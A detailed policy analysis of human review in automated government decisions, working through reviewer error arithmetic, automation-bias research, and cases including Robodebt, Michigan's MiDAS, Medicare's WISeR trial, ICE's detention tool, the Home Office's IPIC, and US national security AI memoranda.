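Even useful review can leave many errors uncorrected. In an invented example, a benefits agency's model flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent, and 10% of the flags are wrong. If the agency acted on every flag, it would stop payments to 100 people who had done nothing wrong. Its reviewers spend six minutes on each file and catch 30% of the errors, so 30 of those people keep their payments and 70 lose them. The reviewers also mistakenly clear 5% of the 900 correct flags, so the agency keeps paying 45 fraudulent claims.

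The agency now stops 925 payments, 70 of them wrongly. The share of stops that are wrong falls from 10% to about 7.6%, but the total number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 115, because the reviewers corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 45 new ones. With these figures, review reduces the total only if reviewers overturn fewer than one in 30 correct flags.

The total gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which few people would accept. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent, while the agency may later recover an overpayment. The review is worth having if wrongly stopping a benefit does more than one and a half times as much harm as missing a fraud. An agency could reasonably conclude that it does, but it has to measure both errors first.

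The table shows how the result for the same 1,000 flags changes with reading time, assuming that a reviewer with time to open the source documents catches more errors and overturns fewer correct flags. Apart from the 30% in the original example, the catch rates are guesses.

| Review | Hours | Errors caught | Correct flags overturned | Wrongful stops left | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
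| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two minutes per file | 33 | 10 (10%) | 18 (2%) | 90 | 108 |
| Six minutes per file | 100 | 30 (30%) | 45 (5%) | 70 | 115 |
| Twenty minutes per file | 333 | 70 (70%) | 18 (2%) | 30 | 48 |
| Twenty minutes for 300 random files | 100 | 21 (70% of 30) | 5 (2% of 270) | 79 | 84 |

The thorough sample in the last row takes the same 100 hours as six minutes per file. It leaves nine more people wrongly without their payments but makes 31 fewer wrong decisions overall, so neither choice is plainly better. Only the thorough sample gives the agency a fairly reliable estimate of how often the model is wrong. If the agency could send reviewers the model's least certain flags, the same hours would probably catch more errors. But reviewing only some of the files means that 700 people would lose their payments without any human review, which would violate a rule requiring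 a person to make every final decision.

The same arithmetic applies to the European two-person check. Suppose the 1,000 flags are face matches, and two people each spot 30% of the wrong matches and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones. If both must confirm a match before anyone acts, 49 wrong matches get through, compared with 70 for a single reviewer, because each wrong match has a 70% chance of passing each reviewer. They also wrongly reject about 88 correct matches, up from 45. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but both may be convinced by the same blurred photograph, and the second may simply agree after seeing the first one's signature.

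Making the model more accurate usually helps more than making reviewers more suspicious. If only 2% of the flags were wrong, and reviewers came to trust the model so much that they caught just a tenth of the errors, 18 people would wrongly lose their payments, compared with 70 in the original example. The agency would be reading 1,000 files to find two mistakes, and an official would be right to ask whether the reviewers' time should go to appeals instead. But appeals also leave errors uncorrected. If 28 of the 70 people in the original example appealed and 20 won, 50 would still be without money they were owed.

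### Which features of review have measured support

The best-supported way to improve human review is to give reviewers evidence independent of the AI. In the 2023 aircraft study, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People who can do the task without the software are harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify an output independently and think critically about it. Explanations help less reliably, because very simple or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust.

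The web-search result in *Confirmation bias* suggests that an official has a better chance of disagreeing with a score if they read the bank statements and write down a provisional view before seeing it. None of the rules in the first table requires that order, and Kupor's conditions for hiring allow an official to read the AI's summary first.

The evidence for giving reviewers more reading time is weaker than its importance in the calculation suggests. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the study cannot separate the effect of haste from the effect of missing information. Similarly, the annotation experiment shows that people correct less when correcting takes effort. But a difference of three seconds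 in an online task is poor evidence about whether a caseworker needs six minutes or 20, and none of the rules sets a minimum review time.

The rules agree most on giving reviewers the authority to reject a system's output. The experiments cannot show how much this authority helps, because every participant was free to reject the advice. A reviewer needs the authority to correct a decision, but some participants accepted wrong advice anyway, which suggests that authority does little by itself. An official's freedom to refuse also depends on whether a manager questions each override, and the laboratory tasks did not include managers.

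Indirect evidence supports requiring officials to record their reasons. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task. Requiring a written reason is one way to hold officials accountable, provided they write it themselves. The requirement may backfire if it applies only when officials disagree with the system, because the extra effort could discourage them from correcting it, as extra effort did in the annotation experiment. Asking for a short reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that imbalance.

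An agency can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on laboratory studies. It could mix files with known errors among the real ones, count how many the reviewers reject, and compare the rate between groups of claimants and over time. It would need a safeguard so that a missed error in a test file never stopped a real person's payment. The testing would add little to the hours the agency already spends on review, and it would replace the guessed catch rate in the calculation with a measured one.

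## Benefits and detention

Inquiries, lawsuits and records requests have revealed enough about a few government systems to test the definitions on real decisions. Three concern benefits: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS fraud system, and WISeR, a US Medicare trial that began in 2026. The other two are immigration tools. US officers use one when they decide whether to detain someone, and the UK Home Office uses the other to pick cases for enforcement. The table applies two of the earlier tests as if each rule bound every agency.

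| System | Who decided | AI under the US memo, M-25-21? | "Solely" automated under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Software, at least at the outset | No | Probably |
| MiDAS | Software, in many cases | Probably not | Yes, where nobody reviewed the finding |
| WISeR approvals | Software can approve alone | Probably | Yes, where it does |
| WISeR refusals | A clinician working for a contractor | Probably | No, if the clinician really assesses the request |
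| US detention tool | An immigration officer | Probably not | Depends on what the officer does |
| Home Office tool | A caseworker | Probably not | Depends on what the caseworker does |

Of the five systems, all but WISeR appear to follow rules that officials wrote, so M-25-21, which is limited to AI, leaves them out. The memo would not have covered MiDAS in any case, because it binds federal agencies and Michigan's unemployment office is a state agency. Canada's technology test would cover all five systems.

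### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a recipient's income in each fortnight, but the software used annual income from tax office records. It divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the recipient's income in every fortnight, unless the recipient supplied records that showed otherwise. If this average was higher than the income the recipient had reported, the software calculated a debt.

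Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office has A$26,000 on record, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate that each of the 13 payments was A$425 too high and bill the person A$5,525, though they owed nothing. Averaging is reliably accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped.

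From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

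Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover public money. Recipients could correct the average, but they had to find payslips for jobs they had sometimes left years before. This in effect made the people the agency accused do its checking.

The commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An official who opened the file in the example would probably have noticed that the claimant had no job at the time. But an official told to average income would have produced the same unlawful debt by hand. Human reviewers can catch a misapplied rule much more easily than a bad rule, especially one their managers wrote.

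Tribunals did identify the fault on appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous decisions that rejected income averaging. Each decision corrected one person's debt, but the agency continued to average everyone else's income.

In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The two sums total less than A$1,500 for each person affected.

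The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024. The reform with a fixed starting date is the privacy disclosure duty, which begins on 10 December 2026 and covers government agencies as well as businesses. It would apply to a new Robodebt because it covers computer programs of any kind. However, people reading the privacy policy would learn that software helps to calculate debts, but not that the calculation is unlawful.

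Canada's directive would do more. The directive's exemption for clear criteria set out in law would not have covered averaging, because Australian law required the use of income for each fortnight. The department would have had to publish an impact assessment, but under the 2023 text a person would have had to make the final decision only if the system reached Level III. The British regulator's draft guidance is less helpful, since an agency could argue that "divide by 26" is a simple rule that its staff had set beforehand.

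### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million, to decide fraud cases. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies and could go from a discrepancy to a finding of fraud and then a fine. It searched up to six years back, so people received accusations about claims from as early as 2007.

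The Ford School estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015. The state took money from their paychecks and tax refunds to collect the supposed debts. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had automatically added large penalties.

Two similar error rates for MiDAS, 92% and 93%, measure different things. The 92% rate comes from a February 2016 review by the state auditor, which found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. It probably overstates the error rate among all findings, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't. The 93% rate, which does not depend on who appealed, is the one the state acknowledged for findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud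 claims against Michigan's jobless*.

The same article allows a rough estimate of how much human involvement helped. By the time of an early settlement, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. If those all came from the unreviewed findings, about 21,500 findings were unreviewed, and the other 28,500 presumably had some human involvement. A lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals, which would leave about 15,000 errors among the 28,500, or about half. The estimate combines counts of people and findings and could be well off, but it suggests that the human part of the process in Michigan was also poor.

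Appeals were a weak remedy because many people did not hear of the accusation in time. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency failed to give adequate notice, which prevented people from filing timely appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A rule that offers human review only on request would have helped these people little.

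The main lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The state argued against paying damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs were entitled to compensation. That October the attorney general, Dana Nessel, agreed to pay $20 million. She called this fair compensation for people "falsely accused by their government" (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The sum would come to $500 each if split equally among all 40,000 people, but not everyone wrongly accused was eligible (Michigan Public, 2022). The agency said it wanted people to receive what they were entitled to while it stayed "vigilant against fraud".

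The plaintiffs claimed that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. They would have had the same claim if a clerk had made the accusations, so they did not have to show that MiDAS met any definition of an automated decision or how much it had contributed. This protection depends on someone suing, and in this case final approval came more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

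### Medicare and the review of refusals

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Doctors in traditional Medicare have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model changed this on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the trial until the end of 2031.

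A private technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor can submit the patient's records before treatment, and the company uses software to help judge whether the treatment meets Medicare's existing criteria. The doctor can also treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS requires human review of a request for prior approval only if the answer is a refusal. It wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, but a refusal "cannot be performed solely by technology" and a suitably qualified clinician must review it. A clinician also reviews every claim that arrives without prior approval. Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Nevada among the states whose laws prohibit commercial insurers from relying solely on AI for adverse decisions.

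The main argument for reviewing only refusals is that clinicians' time does the most good there. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 requests. Its software refuses 150, 70 of them wrongly, and approves 850, 20 of them wrongly. Clinicians catch half the errors in the files they read. If they read the 150 refusals, they correct 35 mistakes, or about one for every four files. If they also read the 850 approvals, they find ten more, or one for every 85 files. The mistakes they find among the refusals are also the ones that would have kept patients from treatment.

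This reasoning assumes that a wrong approval costs only money. But in defending WISeR, CMS says it chose these procedures partly because they can cause pain, bleeding and infection in patients who don't need them. On that view, a mistaken automatic approval can also injure a patient, and no clinician at the company will have reviewed it.

The rule also allows a company to approve requests without evaluating them or having a person review them. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to records that the EFF (2026), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

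Delay is a more serious gap for patients. The requirement for a clinician's review does not apply to an unanswered request, because it has been neither approved nor refused. CMS expected answers within three days, but one request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March.

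| Company | State | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | It had sent no decision letters on requests | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial | None released |
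| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its portal missed an extended deadline | None released |

Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. They do show CMS using its powers to set deadlines and threaten to withhold payment from Innovaccer. An April survey of 16 hospitals, in Senator Cantwell's office's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, found that procedures once completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to win approval. The senator opposes the trial, and the survey covers one state.

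Critics object most to CMS paying each company a share of the spending that its refusals avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company earns nothing for a refusal that a doctor overturns through resubmission or appeal, covers the cost of handling unlimited resubmissions, and receives at most one payment for each patient and service. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce payments or end the contract. But the EFF found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%.

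If a company wrongly refuses ten requests and doctors get two of the refusals reversed, the company is still paid for the other eight, less 10% at most, unless an audit finds them. The clinician who must approve each refusal works for that company. The rule therefore ensures that a person takes part, but not that the person has no stake in the result. This weakness is different from automation bias, and the laboratory experiments on reviewers did not test it.

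The available results are consistent with both sides' arguments. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that in Texas, the software and staff approved about 62% of requests at first, and that approvals rose to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore reversed about 58% of the initial refusals (22 of every 38). If the review took place before the company sent out its answer, it removed most of the mistaken or doubtful refusals. If doctors had to ask again, each reversal came after a further wait. Either way, the first-stage refusals were not reliable enough to issue without a physician's review. The approval rates cover a short period in one state.

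Use of the procedures has fallen. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a study published in October. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services that needed no permission did not change significantly, so the trial probably caused the drop. Neprash said the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, considers all the procedures low-value, though some patients might benefit from them. Some of the decline may also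 come from doctors who stopped requesting permission, and those cases get no clinician review.

According to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026), CMS told providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% on 1 June that they were exempt from prior authorization for a year. This spares them paperwork, but who qualifies depends on how accurate the companies' earlier decisions were. CMS has not published comprehensive data on the trial, and 31 House Democrats complained about this in a letter, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

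In May, GAO decided in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that the government should have submitted to Congress. It reasoned partly that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies, because the regional contractors that process Medicare claims still formally approve or deny them but must follow the companies' answers. GAO acknowledged that clinicians must make the final refusals and that the trial's effects were still unclear. The health department replied that the notice was only guidance and that coverage criteria had not changed. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the trial. The trial was still running in early December under temporary funding due to expire on the 11th.

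Government benefits are among the presumed high-impact uses in M-25-21. Under Kupor's reasoning about hiring, a refusal would probably fall outside the definition if the clinician had read the records and written an independent justification. An automatic approval fits the definition better because its only justification is the software's output. An agency that followed the wording closely could end up applying the safeguards to approvals but not to the refusals patients fear.

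### A tool that recommends only detention

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, an officer can often release the person while the immigration case continues. Since about 2013, ICE has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to inform that decision. Its inputs include family and community ties, according to Bronx Times' *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE*. The program rates how likely the person is to flee or endanger the public and recommends an outcome, but the officer makes the decision.

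According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as recounted in a federal court's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the program could originally recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed release on bond in 2015 and release without bond in mid-2017, which left detention as the only substantive recommendation.

The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the second change, telling reporters that it had removed the "release" recommendation to align the process with an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Officials can point out that officers kept the power to release people. A president may also order stricter enforcement within the law.

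After the change, an officer had to override the recommendation manually to release someone, according to the NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union. The NYCLU obtained ICE's data through a records request and a lawsuit, and found that the New York field office had almost entirely stopped granting release and bond from 2017. In experiments, reviewers correct software less often when correcting it takes more effort, so one would expect the manual override to have had some effect. But the field office may also have been following the new policy, in which case the tool's influence was small. The data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

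The change also makes the reliance tests hard to apply. A recommendation to detain everyone contains no information about any individual, so it is odd to call it the basis for detaining a particular person. Officials effectively made the decision for everyone in 2017, when they removed the other options, although US law requires an individual decision in these cases. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* argues that ICE was holding people whom a neutral magistrate would probably have released with few conditions.

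*ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, recommended a formal policy on when officers should use the tool and how they should document their reasons, especially when they depart from its recommendation. This is sensible for a tool that can recommend several outcomes, but once detention is the only substantive recommendation, every release is a departure, so the extra paperwork applies to releases.

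In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued over the New York practice in a class action known as *Velesaca v. Decker*. The court issued a preliminary injunction, and in December 2020 the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce it. The NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the modified tool, and that an ICE official had testified that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive custody policy or practice in order to comply. The case ended in a settlement that gives everyone whom ICE's New York office arrests the right to a fair assessment for release.

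The settlement does not seem to have restored release for long. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). They calculated a detention rate of 99.8%, which implies about 500 people. Much of that period fell under the Biden administration, so the change of president does not explain the rate. The records do not show how the tool rated these people.

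A government court filing from another lawsuit, *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), shows that ICE was still running the assessment that autumn. It lists people in ICE custody with ratings for risk to public safety and risk of flight, next to a column for the assessment's final decision. Several entries are for people whose detention the government marked "non-mandatory".

The tool resembles the immigration risk assessments that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, but the presumption covers only AI. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication of the tool's scoring method, which appears to rely on factors and weights that officials chose. If so, the memo does not apply. ICE must apply the safeguards for high-impact AI to Mobile Fortify, its newer face-matching app, because the app carries that label. It probably does not have to apply any of them to the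 older tool, even though that tool bears directly on whether someone stays detained.

### The Home Office's case-prioritising tool

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants caseworkers should consider for particular decisions or enforcement action. It began as a pilot in 2016 and has been in regular use since 2019 or 2020. Its rules now cover preparation for removal, failed applications to the scheme for EU citizens already living in Britain, and referrals to other departments that can impose sanctions. The removal caseload includes about 41,000 asylum seekers, according to Eastern Eye (2024). The recommendations can concern children as well as adults.

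The government says the tool saves time by guiding caseworkers on which cases to handle first, and that the caseworkers make the decisions. This defence has some merit, since a department with tens of thousands of open cases must put them in some order, and written criteria may be fairer than chance or each official's habits. Critics reply that caseworkers may simply accept what the tool suggests. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, recounts that the group spent a year on records requests before it received any details.

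The training materials among those records support the critics on one point. Caseworkers must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, according to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*. If an explanation takes five minutes, a caseworker who rejects six recommendations in a day spends half an hour more than a colleague who accepts them all. The explanations help the Home Office find faults in the program, but it learns nothing from them about bad recommendations that caseworkers accepted.

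The missing explanations matter under the UK's test of meaningful human involvement, because the ICO's draft guidance calls for a record of what the reviewer did. The Home Office's method produces such a record when the caseworker disagreed with the program, but those decisions are the least likely to count as solely automated. If someone challenged an accepted recommendation, the file might contain only the program's output and a click. The department could still prove involvement with other evidence, such as the caseworker's notes or how long they had the file open.

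Outsiders have had difficulty testing any of this. The ICO describes IPIC as part of the Home Office's "Business Rules programme". The ICO also rules on freedom of information disputes, and in a case about the records it decided that the Home Office could withhold the redacted parts under an exemption for immigration controls. The usual justification for such secrecy is that someone who knew the exact rules might be able to avoid enforcement. The people the program selects also cannot see which rule applied or whether the data behind it were correct.

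On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a 94-page formal complaint with the same regulator. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the group alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they cannot challenge processing they don't know about. The group wants the regulator to act on two tools, and a ruling against the Home Office could stop it from using them, according to Computer Weekly.

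The second tool in the complaint is the newer Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps officials decide every three months whether people on immigration bail should continue to wear a GPS tag or carry a tracking device. The Home Office used it for 1,768 reviews between May and August 2023. Another three months of constant location tracking is a serious restriction for the person tracked, but an official may see little to decide because the person's situation stays the same. A rule that required human review only of new restrictions would not cover it.

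## National security systems and security clearances

The memo M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, so an agency needs no determination, waiver or pilot certificate to use AI in them without the memo's safeguards. A separate set of rules covered these systems until June 2026, when President Trump revoked those rules and ordered new ones, which the government does not appear to have published.

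### What counts as a national security system

The definition comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a law on the security of US government computers. An information system is a national security system if its function, operation or use involves any of these:

1. intelligence activities;
2. cryptologic work (making and breaking codes) related to national security;
3. command and control of military forces;
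4. equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
5. a role critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies as a national security system, whatever it does, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress made one exception, which applies only to the fifth item. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, do not count as critical to a mission.

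The national security exclusion therefore depends on the system, not on the decision it supports. Suppose the Energy Department uses the same AI model to rank candidates for promotion on an unclassified network and a classified one. M-25-21 can apply to the ranking on the unclassified network but not to the ranking on the classified one, even though the candidates have just as much to lose. The exception for personnel management does not change this result, because the network's classified protection makes it a national security system.

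Civilian agencies run many such systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on cybersecurity, requires each agency to keep an inventory of them. It also orders a working group to "deconflict" the identification of these systems in civilian agencies, which suggests that agencies have not always identified them the same way. NSPM-12 uses a wider definition that adds systems run by or for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies if a breach would have a debilitating effect on their missions. A Pentagon personnel database could therefore be a national security system under NSPM-12 but not under M-25-21.

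Secrecy and authority are the main reasons for excluding these systems from civilian AI rules. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish inventories and explain their determinations, which could show an adversary what an intelligence service can detect. The 2014 Act also withholds most of OMB's information security powers over national security systems. Both are good reasons for separate rules, but secrecy is a poor reason for leaving a tool untested or its operators untrained. The rules issued in 2024 required testing and training inside these systems without making the results public.

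The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act covers a military system if a police force later uses it for ordinary law enforcement. The Act would also cover an immigration check that runs on a defence ministry's servers, whereas the US exclusion could exempt it because of where it runs. But the Act does not define national security, so a government has some room to describe a borderline use in those terms.

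Canada's directive, as adopted in 2019, also excluded national security systems. The exclusion has less effect in Canada because the directive covers only administrative decisions about people, so it would not apply to code-breaking or military command anyway. It matters mostly for decisions such as the security screening of public servants.

### The 2024 framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied it and set rules for AI used as a component of a national security system. Every federal use of AI was to fall under either the framework or the civilian memo. The framework prohibited nine uses and presumed seven others to be high-impact, and several subjects appeared on both lists.

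| Subject | Prohibited | Presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration status | AI makes the final determination | AI controls or significantly influences the determination |
| Biometric data | Inferring someone's religion, race or politics from biometrics alone | Tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
| Intelligence reports | Issuing analysis based solely on AI without a sufficient warning | Using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis |
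| Individuals as suspects | Targeting people solely for exercising their legal rights | Classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat |
| Nuclear and other dangerous materials | Removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decision | Designing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials |
| Harm to civilians | Estimating casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | No separate entry |

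The high-impact list also included the uses on the civilian memo's lists when they occurred in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. The framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive.

The framework set different thresholds for how much a decision had to rely on AI. Its general definition of high-impact AI used the familiar "principal basis" wording. For the listed uses, it was enough that the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome. A separate category covered AI that was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on federal personnel, including soldiers and people with a federal job offer.

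These lower thresholds would have mattered for software that scores employees on how likely they are to leak secrets. A security officer might read a high score, interview the employee and recommend dismissal because of what the employee admitted. On Kupor's reading of "principal basis" in hiring, the interview justifies the dismissal and the score only started the inquiry. The 2024 framework would probably have covered the software, because the software classified the employee as an insider threat "in order to inform" a decision about that person's employment.

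Agencies had 180 days to begin applying the safeguards. Most resembled the civilian ones, including a risk assessment, realistic testing, an independent evaluation where practicable, and training for operators. Agencies also had to counter overreliance on the software, such as automation bias. When AI that affected personnel had informed an adverse decision, agencies had to tell the people concerned. The framework's examples of such decisions included one on "access to classified information". Anyone who disputed a decision was to receive timely human consideration, "where practicable".

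The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year and could renew the waiver. One ground for a waiver, "exceptionally grave damage to national security", does not appear in M-25-21. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish their total number of waivers each year. The inventories of high-impact uses went to the president's national security adviser. The framework gave nobody a right to sue, so an outsider could have done little if an agency ignored it.

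### NSPM-11 and the policy it ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance, including the framework and its lists.

NSPM-11 has no list of high-impact uses. It bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It also requires that AI be tested and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Commanders, directors and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties and privacy. The memo does not require a person to review decisions about individuals.

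NSPM-11 left the detail to a new policy on AI in national security systems. It assigned that policy to OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the National Security Agency. The policy must include implementation and reporting requirements, and should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

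The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December, neither the committee nor OMB appeared to have published the policy, and there was no sign of press coverage. They may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without making it public. A classified annex was due on the same date, so the people affected may be unable to read some of the new rules.

If the policy does follow M-25-21, it will restore some of what the framework provided and extend appeals beyond personnel. M-25-21 offers human review and appeal, "when appropriate", to anyone affected by a high-impact use, while the framework offered appeal only to personnel. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses and no separate entry for classifying people as security threats. Its employment category also depends on "a principal basis", a stricter test than "a significant basis". The drafters could keep the broader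 2024 wording for these subjects, since "to the extent appropriate" lets them depart from the civilian memo in either direction.

The administration's reasons are speed and the chain of command. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the Biden memo was full of "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on a single vendor. It presents the chain of command, from voters through the president to the soldier, as the safeguard. A commander can be dismissed or court-martialled, which provides more direct accountability than a completed impact assessment.

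Some outside experts see less of a break than either side suggests. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz write as former national security officials. Horowitz finds more continuity than change and approves of making humans responsible, but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, because the memo does not settle who decides what is lawful. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, regards NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution. That is fair in comparison with Trump's own 2025 orders, which aimed to remove restrictions, but the memo has far fewer specific duties than the 2024 framework.

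The privacy group EPIC makes that comparison in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objects that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without telling them how, which has become a stronger objection since June because the new policy is apparently still absent. EPIC also criticises the memo's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. This wording is less restrictive than it looks, since the memo separately requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, and a presidential memo cannot cancel anyone's constitutional rights. The wording could still influence which complaints a commander takes seriously.

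Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more favourable to the memo and calls its civil liberties commitments unusually clear, but notes that no dedicated oversight or reporting requirement enforces them. Commanders accountable for wrongful decisions first have to learn about them, and the framework's personnel rules at least gave the people affected a reason to complain.

### What applies in the meantime

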